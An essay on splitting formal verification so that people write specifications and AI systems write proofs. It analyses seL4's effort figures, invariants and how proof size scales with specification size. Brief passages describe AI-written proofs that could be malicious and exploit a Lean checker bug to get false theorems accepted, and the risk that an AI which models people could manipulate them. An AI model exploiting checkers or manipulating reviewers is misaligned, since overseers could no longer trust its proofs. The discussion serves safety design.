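# Dividing formal verification between human specification writers and AI provers

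## Specifications, proofs and the proposal to divide the work

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer program behaves as a precise description requires. This description, called the formal specification, is a set of statements in a logical language about what the program must do. The code that runs is the implementation. Most software has no such proof, and its developers instead test it by running it on chosen inputs and looking at the results.

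Gerwin Klein's *Correct OS kernel?* gives a small example of what testing can miss. A fragment of code compares two integers, x and y, and computes x/y if x is smaller and y/x otherwise. Two tests, one with x=4 and y=2 and one with x=8 and y=16, run every line and every branch without error. But the fragment divides by zero when x=−1 and y=0, and when x=0 and y=−1. Any human tester would spot this in one line of code, but there is no easy way to find all such cases in a large program. Someone trying to prove that the fragment never fails would have to show that the divisor is never zero, and would get stuck at exactly the two faulty divisions.

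A proof of this kind covers every input, but it shows only that the implementation meets the specification, so the proof's value depends heavily on what the specification contains.

### Specifying a sorting function

Gernot Heiser, one of the developers of the operating-system kernel seL4, has a good illustration. In Heiser (2025), *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification*, he takes a function that receives a list of integers, A, and should return the same integers in increasing order. Call the returned list R and the length of A n. His conditions are roughly these:

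1. R is a list of integers.
2. R has length n, the same as A.
3. R is in order: R<sub>i−1</sub> ≤ R<sub>i</sub> whenever 0 < i < n.
4. Every element of R occurs somewhere in A.
5. Every integer occurs exactly as many times in R as in A.

The ordering condition is what people mean by "sorted", so a hurried author might end the specification there. But a program could meet the first three conditions by counting the numbers in A, ignoring their values and returning 0, 1, 2 and so on up to n−1. Given [7, 3, 9], it would return [0, 1, 2], which is a list of integers, has the right length and is in order. One could write a valid proof that this program meets the three conditions, even though it is useless as a sorting function.

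Condition 4 rules out this program because 0, 1 and 2 do not occur in [7, 3, 9]. It does not rule out a program that returns [0, 0, 1] when given [1, 0, 1]. That output has the right length, is in order and contains only values from the input, but one of the 1s has become a 0.

Heiser remarks that the first four conditions would be enough if no number appeared twice in the input, but the output would also have to contain no repeats. For [7, 3, 9], the answer [3, 3, 3] passes all four. Condition 5 rules out such wrong answers whether or not the input has repeats. In symbols, it is count(v, R) = count(v, A) for every integer v, and it implies the conditions on length and membership. Heiser gave condition 5 only in words, joking that he would be sure to get a more formal version wrong. But sorting is about as simple as a specification gets, and he has spent much of his career around verified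 software.

The same code can satisfy both the weak specification and the strong one, but each added condition increases the amount to prove.

All five conditions together constrain only the returned value, so a program that sorts correctly and also sends a copy of the list to a stranger satisfies them. Whether that matters depends on who might want the list and what they can access. Security engineers record such facts in a threat model, which states what an attacker can do and observe and what the system must protect. An attacker-aware specification is one whose author chose its properties and assumptions with a threat model in mind.

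### seL4 and its layers

The best-known large example of formal verification is seL4, a microkernel of 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code (instructions written almost directly in the processor's own language). An operating system's kernel is the part that runs with unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine everything else on the machine. A microkernel keeps that part very small and leaves file systems, networking and device drivers to ordinary programs. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported a machine-checked proof that the C code always follows its specification. To their knowledge, it was the first such proof for a complete, general-purpose operating-system kernel.

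The proof connects three descriptions of the same kernel, and the scheduler, which decides what the processor works on next, shows how they differ.

The abstract specification is at the top. It describes the effect of every interrupt, every fault and every request a program can make of the kernel, but leaves open how the kernel produces those effects. It sets no scheduling policy, so the kernel may switch to any thread (a strand of a running program) that is ready to run, or to a special idle thread that does nothing.

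The executable specification below it fixes the method. The kernel's designers wrote a prototype in Haskell, a programming language close to mathematical notation, and a tool translated the prototype into the language of the proof. In this specification, the scheduler keeps a queue of threads for each priority level, searches the queues from the highest priority down and switches to the first thread that can run. If it finds none, it switches to the idle thread.

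The C code, which programmers wrote by hand for speed, is at the bottom. It contains the pointers, arrays and other features of a fast kernel, and it implements the same queues.

A refinement proof links each layer to the one above by showing that the more abstract version allows everything the more detailed version can do. The usual method goes one step at a time. The proof defines when a detailed state and an abstract state match, then shows that whenever the detailed version takes a step from a matching pair, the abstract version can take a step that leaves the two matching again. Suppose the executable specification switches to thread 12 because that thread came first in its queue. The abstract specification permits a switch to any runnable thread, so a matching step exists, provided that thread 12 is also runnable in the abstract state. Klein and colleagues proved that the executable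 specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one, so the C code refines the abstract specification.

People can study the short abstract description of the kernel and draw conclusions about the longer C code. If every run of the abstract kernel that starts in a state with property P ends in a state with property Q, the same is true of the C code. Klein and colleagues point out that some security properties do not have this form and so do not carry over automatically.

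Steps like the one with thread 12 usually depend on facts about the rest of the system. The queues, for instance, repeat information that the kernel also keeps with each thread, and the proof has to show that the two always agree. A statement about the system's state that every operation must preserve is called an invariant. Some of seL4's invariants are easy to state. For example, the idle thread is always in the state "idle", and in a list whose entries point both forwards and backwards, each backward pointer leads to the right entry. They are laborious to prove because the proof has to cover every operation in the kernel, including those that have nothing to do with the list. Some operations, such as adding an entry to a list, also break an invariant temporarily and have to restore it before they finish. Klein and colleagues proved more than 150 invariants.

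Every such proof relies on trusted assumptions, which it does not prove. For seL4 in 2009, these included the correctness of the C compiler, the assembly code, the code that starts the kernel and the hardware. For some versions of the kernel, the seL4 project now also lists a proof that the compiled machine code matches the C, and proofs that the specification enforces security properties such as confidentiality. Its developers add that users may still expect things of the kernel that none of these properties cover.

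### Why the author of a proof does not need to be trusted

The seL4 team wrote its proofs in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant. In a proof assistant, a person states definitions and theorems in a formal language and builds proofs of them with the program's help. Lean, the other proof assistant most relevant here, works similarly. Users rarely write out every logical inference and instead call tactics, small programs that search for the missing steps.

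Tactics can have bugs and people can make mistakes, but this does little harm because a proof checker, a much smaller program, accepts the finished proof only if each step follows from the rules of the logic. Finding a proof may take months of ingenuity, but a computer can check it routinely. Lecture notes from MIT therefore group tactics, automation and code generated by language models together as "untrusted search". In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) thinks writing proofs is among the best uses of language models, since the checker rejects nonsense and the model must try again.

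Lean's developers are more guarded. In The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, they distinguish honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are written to mislead the user or exploit the system. They put unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. For high-risk cases they recommend a stricter procedure, which starts with someone writing the theorem in a trusted file. A tool called comparator then builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment, runs it through one or more checkers outside that environment, and confirms that it proves the theorem in the trusted file.

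After all this, users must still trust the logic itself, the isolation, the comparator tool, the theorem in the trusted file, and that the checkers don't all share a fault. Lean's developers distinguish whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means. A checker checks only whether the proof is valid. In the sorting example, it would accept a proof about the program that returns [0, 1, 2].

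Checkers do have faults. In July 2026 Lean's developers announced, in The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), that they had fixed one that let a malicious program get any theorem accepted, including false ones, even when the user followed the strict procedure. Such a fault matters more when the author searches hard for anything the checker will accept than when a human author makes honest mistakes, which are unlikely to trigger it.

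### The proposal

*What the Proofs Assume*, from the seL4 project, observes that people are good at creating proofs and computers are very good at checking them. The seL4 team worked this way. Under the proposed division, machines would also create the proofs, and people would write the specification.

In Kleppmann's basic version of the proposal, an AI writes the code and the proofs, a checker rejects whatever is invalid, and the difficulty moves to defining the specification correctly. Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), described in *Lean* a general-purpose AI that has already rewritten zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and then proved the result correct, which he had not expected to be possible yet.

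In the stricter version considered here, people write the threat model and turn it into an abstract specification, the security properties the system must have, and the assumptions it may make. They give this formal text to a restricted prover, an AI trained or built so that it does not learn to predict people. The prover writes proofs, and perhaps code, and sends them to a proof checker. Only what the checker accepts goes into the system.

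seL4's layers suggest where the line would fall. The abstract specification is on the human side. The invariants belong to the proof, so the prover would have to find them. It could write the executable specification too, because a mistake there would either make the refinement proof fail or do no harm; Klein and colleagues say for this reason that the translation from Haskell is not critical to correctness. They say the opposite about the translation of the C code into Isabelle, since an error at that point would leave them with a proof about some other program. People would therefore have to answer for that translation as well, along with the remaining trusted assumptions.

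Kleppmann puts no limit on what the AI may know about people. Kumar and Garrabrant gave reasons for such a limit in 2019. They argued that when work looks good to the people judging it, this is better evidence that it is good if the AI has no model of those people. They also argued that an AI that models people accurately is close to one that can manipulate them. They give theorem proving as an example of a task that can be fully specified without reference to people.

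Whether this division of work succeeds depends partly on how much it leaves for people to do. The seL4 team spent about four person-months on the abstract specification and about eleven person-years on the proofs specific to the kernel, so an AI that took over the proofs would remove most of the labour if those four person-months cover all the work of specifying. Success also depends on whether an AI can write proofs without knowledge about people. A general-purpose AI verified zlib, but that is not evidence about whether a system deliberately built without such knowledge could do the same.

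Specifying and proving may not be separate jobs. A proof attempt can fail because the prover is not good enough, the code is wrong, or the specification is wrong. If the specification is wrong, people have to change it, and they will want information from the prover about what went wrong and what change would help. The checker only examines proofs, so people have to judge for themselves any suggestion to weaken a theorem.

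## Where the effort went in seL4, and what would remain for people

seL4's four person-months of specification and eleven person-years of proof belong to a longer list of effort figures. Klein and colleagues published most of it in 2009, and Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, added the later work on security. The line counts below are from 2009.

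| Work | Effort | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Haskell prototype, including design, documentation and testing | 2 person-years | 5,700 lines |
| C code | 0.2 person-years (2 person-months) | 8,700 lines |
| Abstract specification | 0.3 person-years (4 person-months) | 4,900 lines |
| Executable specification | 0.2 person-years (3 person-months) | 13,000 lines, translated automatically |
| Reusable tools and libraries | 9 person-years | |
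| First refinement proof: the executable specification refines the abstract one | 8 person-years | 110,000 lines |
| Second refinement proof: the C code refines the executable specification | 3 person-years | 55,000 lines |
| **Kernel and correctness proof together** | **22.7 person-years** | |
| Integrity, added later | 7.4 person-months | |
| Confidentiality, added later | 40.7 person-months | |

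Integrity here means that no program can change data without authorisation, and confidentiality means that no program can read or infer data without authorisation. The confidentiality figure includes changes to the specification and the scheduler that the proof turned out to need.

The figures for the two security properties are the most reliable, because the team recorded every contributor's effort week by week. Klein and colleagues describe the other entries in this table, including the four person-months, as rough, conservative estimates.

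### How much of the work was specification

The correctness proof took 20.5 person-years, which covers everything in the table down to the second refinement except the Haskell prototype and the C code. The abstract specification took four person-months, about 1.6% of that. But nine of the 20.5 person-years went into reusable work, such as a formal model of the C language, proof automation and libraries of proved facts. Excluding that work, the specification's share is about 3%.

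One can also argue that the Haskell prototype counts as specification work, because its developers decided how the kernel would work while writing it, and the executable specification is a translation of the prototype. Adding the prototype to the two specifications gives 2.5 person-years, or about 11% of the 22.7 total.

The 11% is worth taking seriously because the people who wrote the abstract specification were largely describing a kernel that their colleagues had already worked out. According to *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017), the team wrote the executable specification first, then the abstract one, then the C code. They also designed larger new features in Haskell before adding them to the abstract specification. Four person-months may therefore be too short for someone starting from a list of requirements.

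Specification took a much larger share of the effort in later work on the same kernel. The team wrote capDL, a model that describes seL4 in terms of capabilities, which are tokens that give the program holding them authority over something, such as a stretch of memory. Writing the capDL model took 7.2 person-months, and proving that the abstract specification refines it took 17.2, so specification was about 30% of the work. A machine that did all the capDL proving would have cut the human effort by a factor of 3.4. The same calculation gives a factor of about 34 for the abstract specification and the eleven person-years of proof beneath it.

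The most likely explanation is that the hard proving had already been done. The capDL proof links two fairly abstract descriptions and doesn't involve the C code, and Klein and colleagues say that proofs of this kind took much less effort because they could build on the correctness proof.

By contrast, almost all the work of verifying the fastpath, a hand-tuned version of the code that passes messages between programs, was proving. One experienced engineer spent about five person-months proving it correct against the team's existing abstract specification, which included writing a separate executable specification of the new code.

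### Twenty person-years and 200,000 lines

People who cite seL4 usually give a figure larger than eleven person-years. Kleppmann gives 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Among recent papers on AI provers, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) gives approximately 20 person-years, and *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) gives roughly 200,000 lines.

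Heiser calls this summary "quite incorrect" in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification*. The 20 person-years include the reusable tools, and the proof of seL4 itself took 11. The 200,000 lines include program-generated proofs. People wrote 165,000 of them, which are the 110,000 and 55,000 lines in the table. The 2009 paper supports him, since it says the 200,000 lines include the framework, the libraries and generated proofs. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, may have caused some of the confusion, because its *Proof Statistics* page describes all 200,000 lines as manually written.

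Kleppmann calculates from the larger figures that each line of C needed 23 lines of proof and half a person-day. The smaller figures give 19 lines of proof and, at 220 working days a year, just over a quarter of a person-day. Each line of the abstract specification needed about 34 lines of proof.

The seL4 team wrote 4,900 lines of abstract specification in four person-months, or about 1,200 lines per person-month, and 165,000 lines of proof in eleven person-years, or about 1,250 lines per person-month. Lines are a crude measure, but by this measure the specification took less effort because it was shorter. In 2017, Klein and colleagues compared six seL4 proofs and three specifications and found that effort grew roughly in proportion to length. The Haskell prototype went much more slowly, at about 240 lines per person-month, as one would expect if most of the thinking about the design happened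 there.

The team has kept extending the 2009 proof to new properties, features and kinds of hardware. By 2014 it was maintaining 480,000 lines of proofs and specifications, and by 2017 the proofs alone, including those for components that run on top of the kernel, had passed 600,000 lines. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* gives nearly 1 million lines, and seL4's *Fact Sheet* now gives 1.3 million. The effort figures above exclude most of this growth.

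### Invariants

The first refinement took eight of the eleven person-years of proof. Klein and colleagues report that 80% of those eight, or about 6.4 person-years, went into invariants, and the other 20% went into showing that the steps of the two specifications match. The C proof took less effort partly because the team avoided proving any invariants about the C code.

The seL4 invariants fall into four kinds. One kind concerns raw memory: no object sits at address 0, every object starts at an address that is a multiple of its size, and no two objects overlap. Another kind concerns types. Each object in the kernel has a definite type, and a reference that should lead to a thread must lead to a thread and not to leftover data. A programming language with strict types would guarantee part of this automatically. In seL4 the proofs were automatic for large parts of the code, and only two operations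 were difficult: removing an object and reusing its memory for an object of another type. Those two operations are also the main reason many of the other invariants exist.

Data-structure invariants are familiar from programming courses, for example that a list ends where it should and contains no loops. They are easy to state, but the kernel frequently breaks and restores them while it updates its lists.

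The algorithmic invariants are specific to how seL4 works, and they took the most effort. A simple one involves the reply capability, a single-use token that lets a program answer a message. If a reply capability to a thread exists anywhere in memory, that thread must be waiting for a reply.

Reusing memory is a good example of why the kernel needs such facts. Suppose a program holds a capability to a stretch of free memory and asks the kernel to create new objects there. The kernel has to be sure that nothing still refers to whatever was there before. Searching the whole of memory would be far too slow, so it checks only whether that capability has any descendants in a tree that records which capability came from which. The check is sufficient because of invariants like these:

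- If an object contains references to other objects, then a capability to it exists somewhere.
- If a capability points to an object inside a stretch of free memory, it is a descendant of the capability to that stretch.
- If one object refers to another, the other contains a reference that leads back to it, directly or indirectly.

If the capability to a stretch of memory has no descendants, then no capability points to any old object inside it, so none of those objects contains references. If anything elsewhere in the kernel still referred to one of them, that object would contain a reference leading back. Nothing does, so the kernel can safely reuse the memory. The full argument needs further invariants, including one about stretches of free memory inside other stretches, and the team then had to prove that reusing the memory preserves all the invariants.

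Every operation has to preserve every invariant, so a small change to the kernel can require a lot of new proof work. The team added reply capabilities after finishing the first refinement. This changed less than 5% of the code, but proving the kernel correct again took about a person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort. The kernel now created and deleted capabilities in new places, where some of the conditions that made this safe were false, so the team had to change invariants and prove them again for the whole kernel. Verifiers of an earlier kernel, UCLA Secure Unix in the 1970s, had also concluded that invariants dominated the effort.

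### What would remain for people

The seL4 estimates allow a rough calculation of how much work would be left if a machine took over parts of the job, though nobody has measured this. The calculation leaves out the nine person-years spent on tools, since they already exist and a new project could reuse them. The kernel and its correctness proof then come to 2 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 8 + 3 = 13.7 person-years.

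| Division of the work | Calculation | Person-years left for people |
|---|---|---|
| People do everything | | 13.7 |
| A machine does all the proving | 13.7 − 11 | 2.7 |
| A machine does the proving, but people still deal with the invariants | 2.7 + 6.4 | 9.1 |
| A machine does the proving, the design and the code | abstract specification only | 0.3 |

How much work remains for people depends mostly on who finds the invariants. If people do, they keep two thirds of the work, or 9.1 person-years. That figure is probably too high, because it includes 6.4 person-years that cover both thinking of the invariants and proving that every operation preserves them, and the published figures do not separate the two. Klein and colleagues describe the invariants about types and data structures as fairly easy to state, so a machine that was good only at proving would probably still take over a good part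 of the 6.4 person-years.

There is a strong argument for having the machine find the invariants as well as write the proofs. People can read and use the finished theorem without knowing any of the invariants. If the machine proposes an invariant that some operation breaks, it cannot prove that the operation preserves it. If it proposes one that is true but too weak, the refinement proof will fail. Either way, there is no valid proof for the checker to accept, and the machine has to try again.

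Finding the invariants doesn't require knowledge of attackers either. The invariants describe the kernel's own bookkeeping, so the prover would need to know a great deal about pointers and capability trees. Klein and colleagues model a user program as something that may change any memory it has access to in any way, so the proof covers harmless, buggy and malicious programs alike.

The argument has a gap because the seL4 proof leaves out the code that starts the kernel. An invariant must hold when the kernel starts, and every operation must preserve it. The proof covers only the second requirement, so an AI prover could choose an invariant that no real starting state satisfies. Every operation preserves even a condition that is never true, because there is no state in which the condition holds. Someone would therefore have to check that the kernel starts in a state that satisfies the prover's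 invariants, or the proof would have to include the startup code.

Klein and colleagues say the invariants are valuable in themselves because they collect what the team knows to be true of the kernel's data. In one case this knowledge let the developers cut an optimisation from about 20 lines of code to one. Developers could still read invariants found by a machine, but they would probably not know them as well as the people who spent 6.4 person-years on them.

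In 2017, Klein and colleagues wrote that even fully automated provers needed significant help from people, and gave invariants as their first example. The 2.7 figure holds only if a machine can work without this help on a system where almost everything depends on everything else.

The last row of the table is the most doubtful. It assumes that people could write the abstract specification in four person-months without a design to work from, but the seL4 team had a Haskell prototype. The list has no separate entry for working out the requirements or the threats, or for revising the specification, even though the first refinement led to some 300 changes in it. People might also have to repeat some of the nine person-years of work on tools. A machine could write libraries and proof automation, since the checker would catch its mistakes, but a project in a new programming language would need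 a formal model of that language, which people would have to write or at least check.

### Kleppmann's prediction

Kleppmann predicted in his December 2025 post *AI will make formal verification go mainstream* that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. His argument is economic and starts from the seL4 figures. For most systems, he writes, proving the absence of bugs costs more than the bugs are expected to cost, partly because users, not developers, bear much of the cost of bugs. He makes what he calls a wild guess that perhaps a few hundred people in the world can write such proofs. Language models are now getting good at it. An expert still has to guide them, but he expects full automation within a few years. Announcing the post to his newsletter readers, he wrote that proofs "without human input" seemed within reach.

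He also expects AI to make verification more necessary, because people who must review AI-written code by hand save little time. He concedes that specifications will still take expertise, but calls writing one "vastly easier and quicker" than writing the proof by hand.

Correcting his figures weakens the starting point of this argument but barely changes its conclusion. Eleven person-years is still 33 times as much as four person-months. The work that verification would add to building the kernel matters more than this ratio. The Haskell prototype and the C code took 2.2 person-years, and the team would have needed them, or something like them, for an unverified kernel. If a machine did all the proving, people would spend 2.7 person-years on a verified kernel, only about a quarter more than on an unverified one.

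Klein and colleagues put the cost of the 22.7 person-years at $362 per line of code. At the same rate, 2.7 person-years would cost about $43 a line, not counting the cost of the machine. SLOCCount, which estimates costs from code length, gives 4 person-years, or about $64 a line, for an ordinary kernel of seL4's size. The industry rule of thumb for the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying product security, is $1,000 a line. In 2014 Klein and colleagues expected that repeating their work on a new kernel would take 8 person-years, including 6 for the proof, because the tools and experience now existed. They thought that halving the cost once more would make verified software competitive everywhere, at least at seL4's scale, and a machine that did all the proving would cut the cost by more than half.

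If people still had to do the work on invariants, however, they would spend 9.1 person-years, more than four times the 2.2 for an unverified kernel. Most developers would continue to work without proofs. Kleppmann's prediction therefore depends on AI systems that can find invariants for large, tightly connected programs as well as fill in proofs when someone else has supplied the invariants. He does not discuss the difference between these two tasks.

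Mathematics offers some evidence that machines can greatly reduce the work of writing formal proofs. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimated how long people would have taken to write a formal version of OpenAI's 166-page proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. He assumed that a page of a research article takes 20 times as much effort as a page of an undergraduate textbook and arrived at 132,800 person-hours. OpenAI did it in Lean in 17 hours. Cook's figure is a guess based on another guess, and OpenAI's measures elapsed time rather than effort, so the ratio between them is unreliable. The saving would still be very large if Cook's estimate were a hundred times too high, but a mathematical proof doesn't have to keep up with a program whose developers keep changing it.

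Kleppmann's remark that specifications are vastly quicker to write than proofs fits seL4's abstract specification well. It fits the capDL model less well, since the proof there took only 2.4 times as long as the specification. The published figures don't show whether it holds for security properties. Integrity and confidentiality took 48.1 person-months together, and Klein and colleagues do not separate the time spent deciding what the properties should say from the time spent proving them. They developed the model of who may access what alongside the integrity proof. As an illustration, if specification had taken the same 30% share as it did for capDL, it would have come to about 14 person-months, though the real share could be much smaller. An attacker-aware specification has to include this work, and the four person-months spent on the abstract specification don't cover any of it.

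## Specification size against proof size in other verified systems

seL4 has about 34 lines of proof for every line of abstract specification, but the ratio varies widely between verified systems. In April 2025 Heiser compared six of them in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification*. He started from a table in a peer-reviewed paper that he leaves anonymous, and its authors gave him the sizes that the paper lacked. The sizes below are in thousands of lines.

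| System | Proof method | Code | Specification | Proof | Proof per line of code | Proof per line of specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | interactive | 8.5 | 4.9 | 165 | 19 | 34 |
| CertiKOS, a kernel | interactive | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 | 15 | 68 |
| SeKVM, a hypervisor (a program that runs several operating systems on one machine) | interactive | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 | 6.4 | 14 |
| Ironclad, a group of secure applications | automatic | 7.0 | 3.5 | 33 | 4.8 | 9.5 |
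| First unnamed system, in Rust | automatic | 0.5 | 0.6 | 5 | 10 | 8.3 |
| Second unnamed system, in Rust | automatic | 4.6 | 2.3 | 11 | 2.3 | 4.6 |

In an interactive proof, a person directs a proof assistant, as the seL4 team did with Isabelle and the CertiKOS and SeKVM teams did with Coq. In an automatic proof, a program called an SMT solver searches for the proof, and people write only the hints it needs, such as invariants. Ironclad's developers worked this way in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The developers of the two Rust systems used Verus, a similar tool for Rust.

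*Specification and Verification of the UCLA Unix Security Kernel* (Walker, Kemmerer and Popek, 1980) describes a much earlier attempt. According to the 2009 seL4 paper, the UCLA team finished 90% of its specification and 20% of its proofs in five person-years. That total does not separate the two kinds of work, but if the team had divided its time equally between them and continued at the same pace, the whole specification would have taken 2.8 person-years and the whole proof 12.5.

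### Why proof-to-code ratios mislead

The anonymous paper compared the systems only by lines of proof per line of code. Its ratios were 20 for seL4, 15 for CertiKOS, 7 for SeKVM, 5 for Ironclad, and 10 and 7.5 for the Rust systems. Verification seems to have become three or four times more efficient since seL4.

Heiser calls the ratio meaningless because it leaves out how much each team proved. His sorting example showed that the amount to prove can grow while the code stays the same. The code can also change while the specification stays the same. Some sorting algorithms are much longer than others, but a correct version of any of them meets the same five conditions.

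The ratio also depends on what people count. For seL4, Heiser's figures give 19, but those of Trustworthy Systems, which counts 200,000 lines of proof and only the 7,500 lines of verified C, give 27. For the second Rust system, the paper's ratio was 7.5, but the sizes in Heiser's table give 2.3.

The LessWrong forum post *please measure verification burden* proposes a similar ratio for AI agents. It divides the tokens (the units of text a language model processes) that an agent spends on a correct proof by the tokens it spends on a working, tested program. The post also recommends that developers report the style of specification and the variation between tasks, because the burden differs sharply from task to task. Reporting the style of specification matters most, because an agent could get a low ratio by proving very little.

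The proof-to-specification ratio is more useful for dividing the work, since it compares what an AI would write with what people would write. But it is only a fair way to compare systems of different sizes if proofs grow in proportion to specifications. Heiser thinks proofs grow much faster, and his evidence comes mostly from seL4.

### Three relationships in the seL4 data

In seL4, longer specifications tend to go with longer code. For each request that a program can make of seL4, Staples, Kolanski and colleagues counted the lines that handle it in the abstract specification, the executable specification and the C code (*Formal specifications better than function points for code sizing*, 2013). Klein and colleagues reported in 2017 that the length of the C code had a correlation of 0.92 with the length of the abstract specification and 0.95 with that of the executable one. Staples and colleagues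 also used the seL4 manual to count function points, a standard measure of how much a program does for its users. The correlation between function points and the length of the code was only 0.19.

These correlations come from a single kernel. Requests that share code probably also share its specification, so the data points are not fully independent.

Effort also grows with proof length. Staples, Jeffery and Andronick (2014) found a strong linear relationship between person-weeks and lines of proof in nine projects connected with seL4, both for whole projects and for individual people. The 2017 comparison of six seL4 proofs and three specifications gave an R² of 0.914, so a straight line accounts for 91% of the variation in effort. A second comparison, of 24 contributions, gave 0.93. It counted every line that people changed, not just those in the finished proof, and the effort per line was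 very different.

The third relationship is quadratic. *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification* (Matichuk, Murray and colleagues, 2015) found that proof length grew with the square of statement size across 15,018 lemmas, the intermediate results from which people build a large proof. The lemmas came from four parts of the seL4 proof and two other large Isabelle projects, and had about 215,000 lines of proof in total.

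*Automation for Proof Engineering* (Matichuk, 2018) explains how statement size and proof size were measured. The size of a statement is the number of different definitions a reader would need to understand it completely. For the invariant that seL4's idle thread is always in the state "idle", these include the definitions of the idle thread and of a thread's state, and every definition those two rely on, directly or indirectly. The size of a proof is the number of lines in the lemma's own proof plus the lines for every other lemma it depends on within the same project, counting each lemma once.

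A statement can mention definitions that have no bearing on its proof. For instance, "either this property holds or it does not" can be proved in a single step for any property, however complicated. Matichuk therefore used a second measure, the idealised size, which leaves out every definition the proof never uses. The fit improved in all six projects.

| Project | Lemmas | Definitions in the main theorem (idealised) | Lines of proof for the main theorem | R², all definitions | R², idealised |
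|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 invariants | 2,790 | 949 | 32,214 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| seL4 first refinement | 4,143 | 1,746 | 67,856 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| seL4 integrity | 724 | 1,083 | 8,116 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| seL4 confidentiality | 1,665 | 1,323 | 19,579 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| JinjaThreads, a model of a Java-like language | 5,215 | 453 | 39,821 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| A verified SAT solver (a program that solves logical puzzles) | 481 | 57 | 21,788 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

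The curve Matichuk fitted to the seL4 invariants gives about 5,300 lines of proof for a statement with 400 definitions and about 24,300 lines for one with 800, so doubling the statement more than quadruples the length of the proof. He attributes this to the usual structure of such proofs, which the seL4 invariants share. Proving n properties of a program with k lines means showing that each line respects each property, which takes about n × k steps. Larger programs tend to need more properties, so n and k rise together.

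### What the square law leaves uncertain

Statement size differs from specification size. It counts definitions rather than lines, and Matichuk compared lemmas within one project. His data show how proofs lengthen as a team works up from small lemmas to the main theorem of a single system, but they do not directly show how the total proof would grow for a larger system. Klein and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that someone still had to show that statement size and specification size are correlated.

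Nobody can calculate the idealised measure until the proof is finished, because it depends on which definitions the proof uses. It helps explain past effort, but predicting effort requires the cruder measure, which had almost no predictive value for seL4's confidentiality proof.

A curve fitted to one project does not predict proof size in another. The main theorem about the SAT solver needs only 57 definitions but took 21,788 lines of proof, while the integrity theorem for seL4 needs 1,083 definitions and took 8,116 lines. The integrity proof is shorter partly because it builds on the invariants, and Matichuk did not count lines that belong to an earlier project.

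*Mining the Archive of Formal Proofs* (Blanchette, Haslbeck and colleagues) repeated the analysis on the whole Archive of Formal Proofs, an online collection of Isabelle proofs that then had 215 entries. The square law fitted well, with an R² above 0.7, in only 50 of them. In another 50 the R² was between 0.5 and 0.7, and the rest had a worse fit or too few lemmas to test. The entries with the best fit were mainly about software verification, which is somewhat reassuring here, but even among these the multiplier on the squared term ranged from 0.07 to 21.29. In one entry, a formalisation of a language for describing communicating processes, most lemmas had the same statement size because they all mentioned the same large definition, so statement size could not distinguish lemmas with long proofs from those with short ones.

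No formula could predict proof size from specification size for every program. Matichuk notes that a tiny program could be correct only if Fermat's Last Theorem is true, and mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove that theorem. He expects most software not to depend on such hard mathematics, and the work to consist of checking each property against every part of the program. Even so, *Code to Qed, the Project Manager's Guide to Proof Engineering* (2024) describes proof development as still relying heavily on developers' intuition and expertise.

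### The specification's share as systems grow

Heiser, and Klein and colleagues, both combine these findings into a rough rule that proof effort grows with the square of the size of the specification.

Let S be the length of the specification in thousands of lines. If people write specifications at a steady pace, the effort is bS, where b is the effort per thousand lines. If proof effort grows with the square, it is aS² for some constant a. The specification's share of the total is then

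bS / (bS + aS²) = b / (b + aS).

As S grows, the bottom of the fraction grows and the top stays the same, so the share falls.

The seL4 figures give values for a and b. Four person-months for 4,900 lines gives b a value of about 0.82 person-months per thousand lines. Eleven person-years is 132 person-months, and dividing that by 4.9² gives a value of about 5.5 for a. The table applies these values to seL4 and to hypothetical systems a tenth and ten times its size.

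| Specification | Code, if in proportion | Specification effort | Proof effort | Specification's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 490 lines | 850 lines | 0.4 person-months | 1.3 person-months | 23% |
| 4,900 lines (seL4) | 8,500 lines | 4 person-months | 11 person-years | 3% |
| 49,000 lines | 85,000 lines | 3.3 person-years | 1,100 person-years | 0.3% |

By this calculation, an AI that did all the proving would cut the human work by a factor of about 4 on the small system, 34 on seL4 and 330 on the large one. Specifying and proving would take equal effort for a specification of about 150 lines.

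The calculation rests on one data point, seL4, and any growth rule can be scaled to fit one point. A rule in which proofs grow in proportion to specifications would fit just as well, and it would keep the specification's share at 3% for a system of any size. Heiser's other systems offer a weak test. The next table shows how long their proofs would be under each rule, in thousands of lines, if each rule is scaled to match seL4.

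| System | Actual proof | If proofs grow in proportion to the specification | If proofs grow with its square |
|---|---|---|---|
| CertiKOS | 95 | 47 | 13 |
| SeKVM | 24 | 57 | 20 |
| Ironclad | 33 | 118 | 84 |
| First Rust system | 5 | 20 | 2.5 |
| Second Rust system | 11 | 77 | 36 |

The square rule comes closer for every system except CertiKOS, where it underestimates the proof size by a factor of seven. Heiser also remarks on how large the CertiKOS proof is for its specification. The rule should overestimate proof size for the automatic systems, since an SMT solver finds much of the proof, and it does for Ironclad and the second Rust system. The first Rust system has more proof than the rule gives, which Heiser suspects is because the system is very small and some of the work does not shrink with the specification.

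So the specification's share probably falls as systems grow, at least for systems like seL4. The 0.3% in the last row is much less reliable than the direction of the trend, because nobody has verified a system like seL4 at ten times the size.

### Human work if proving is nearly free

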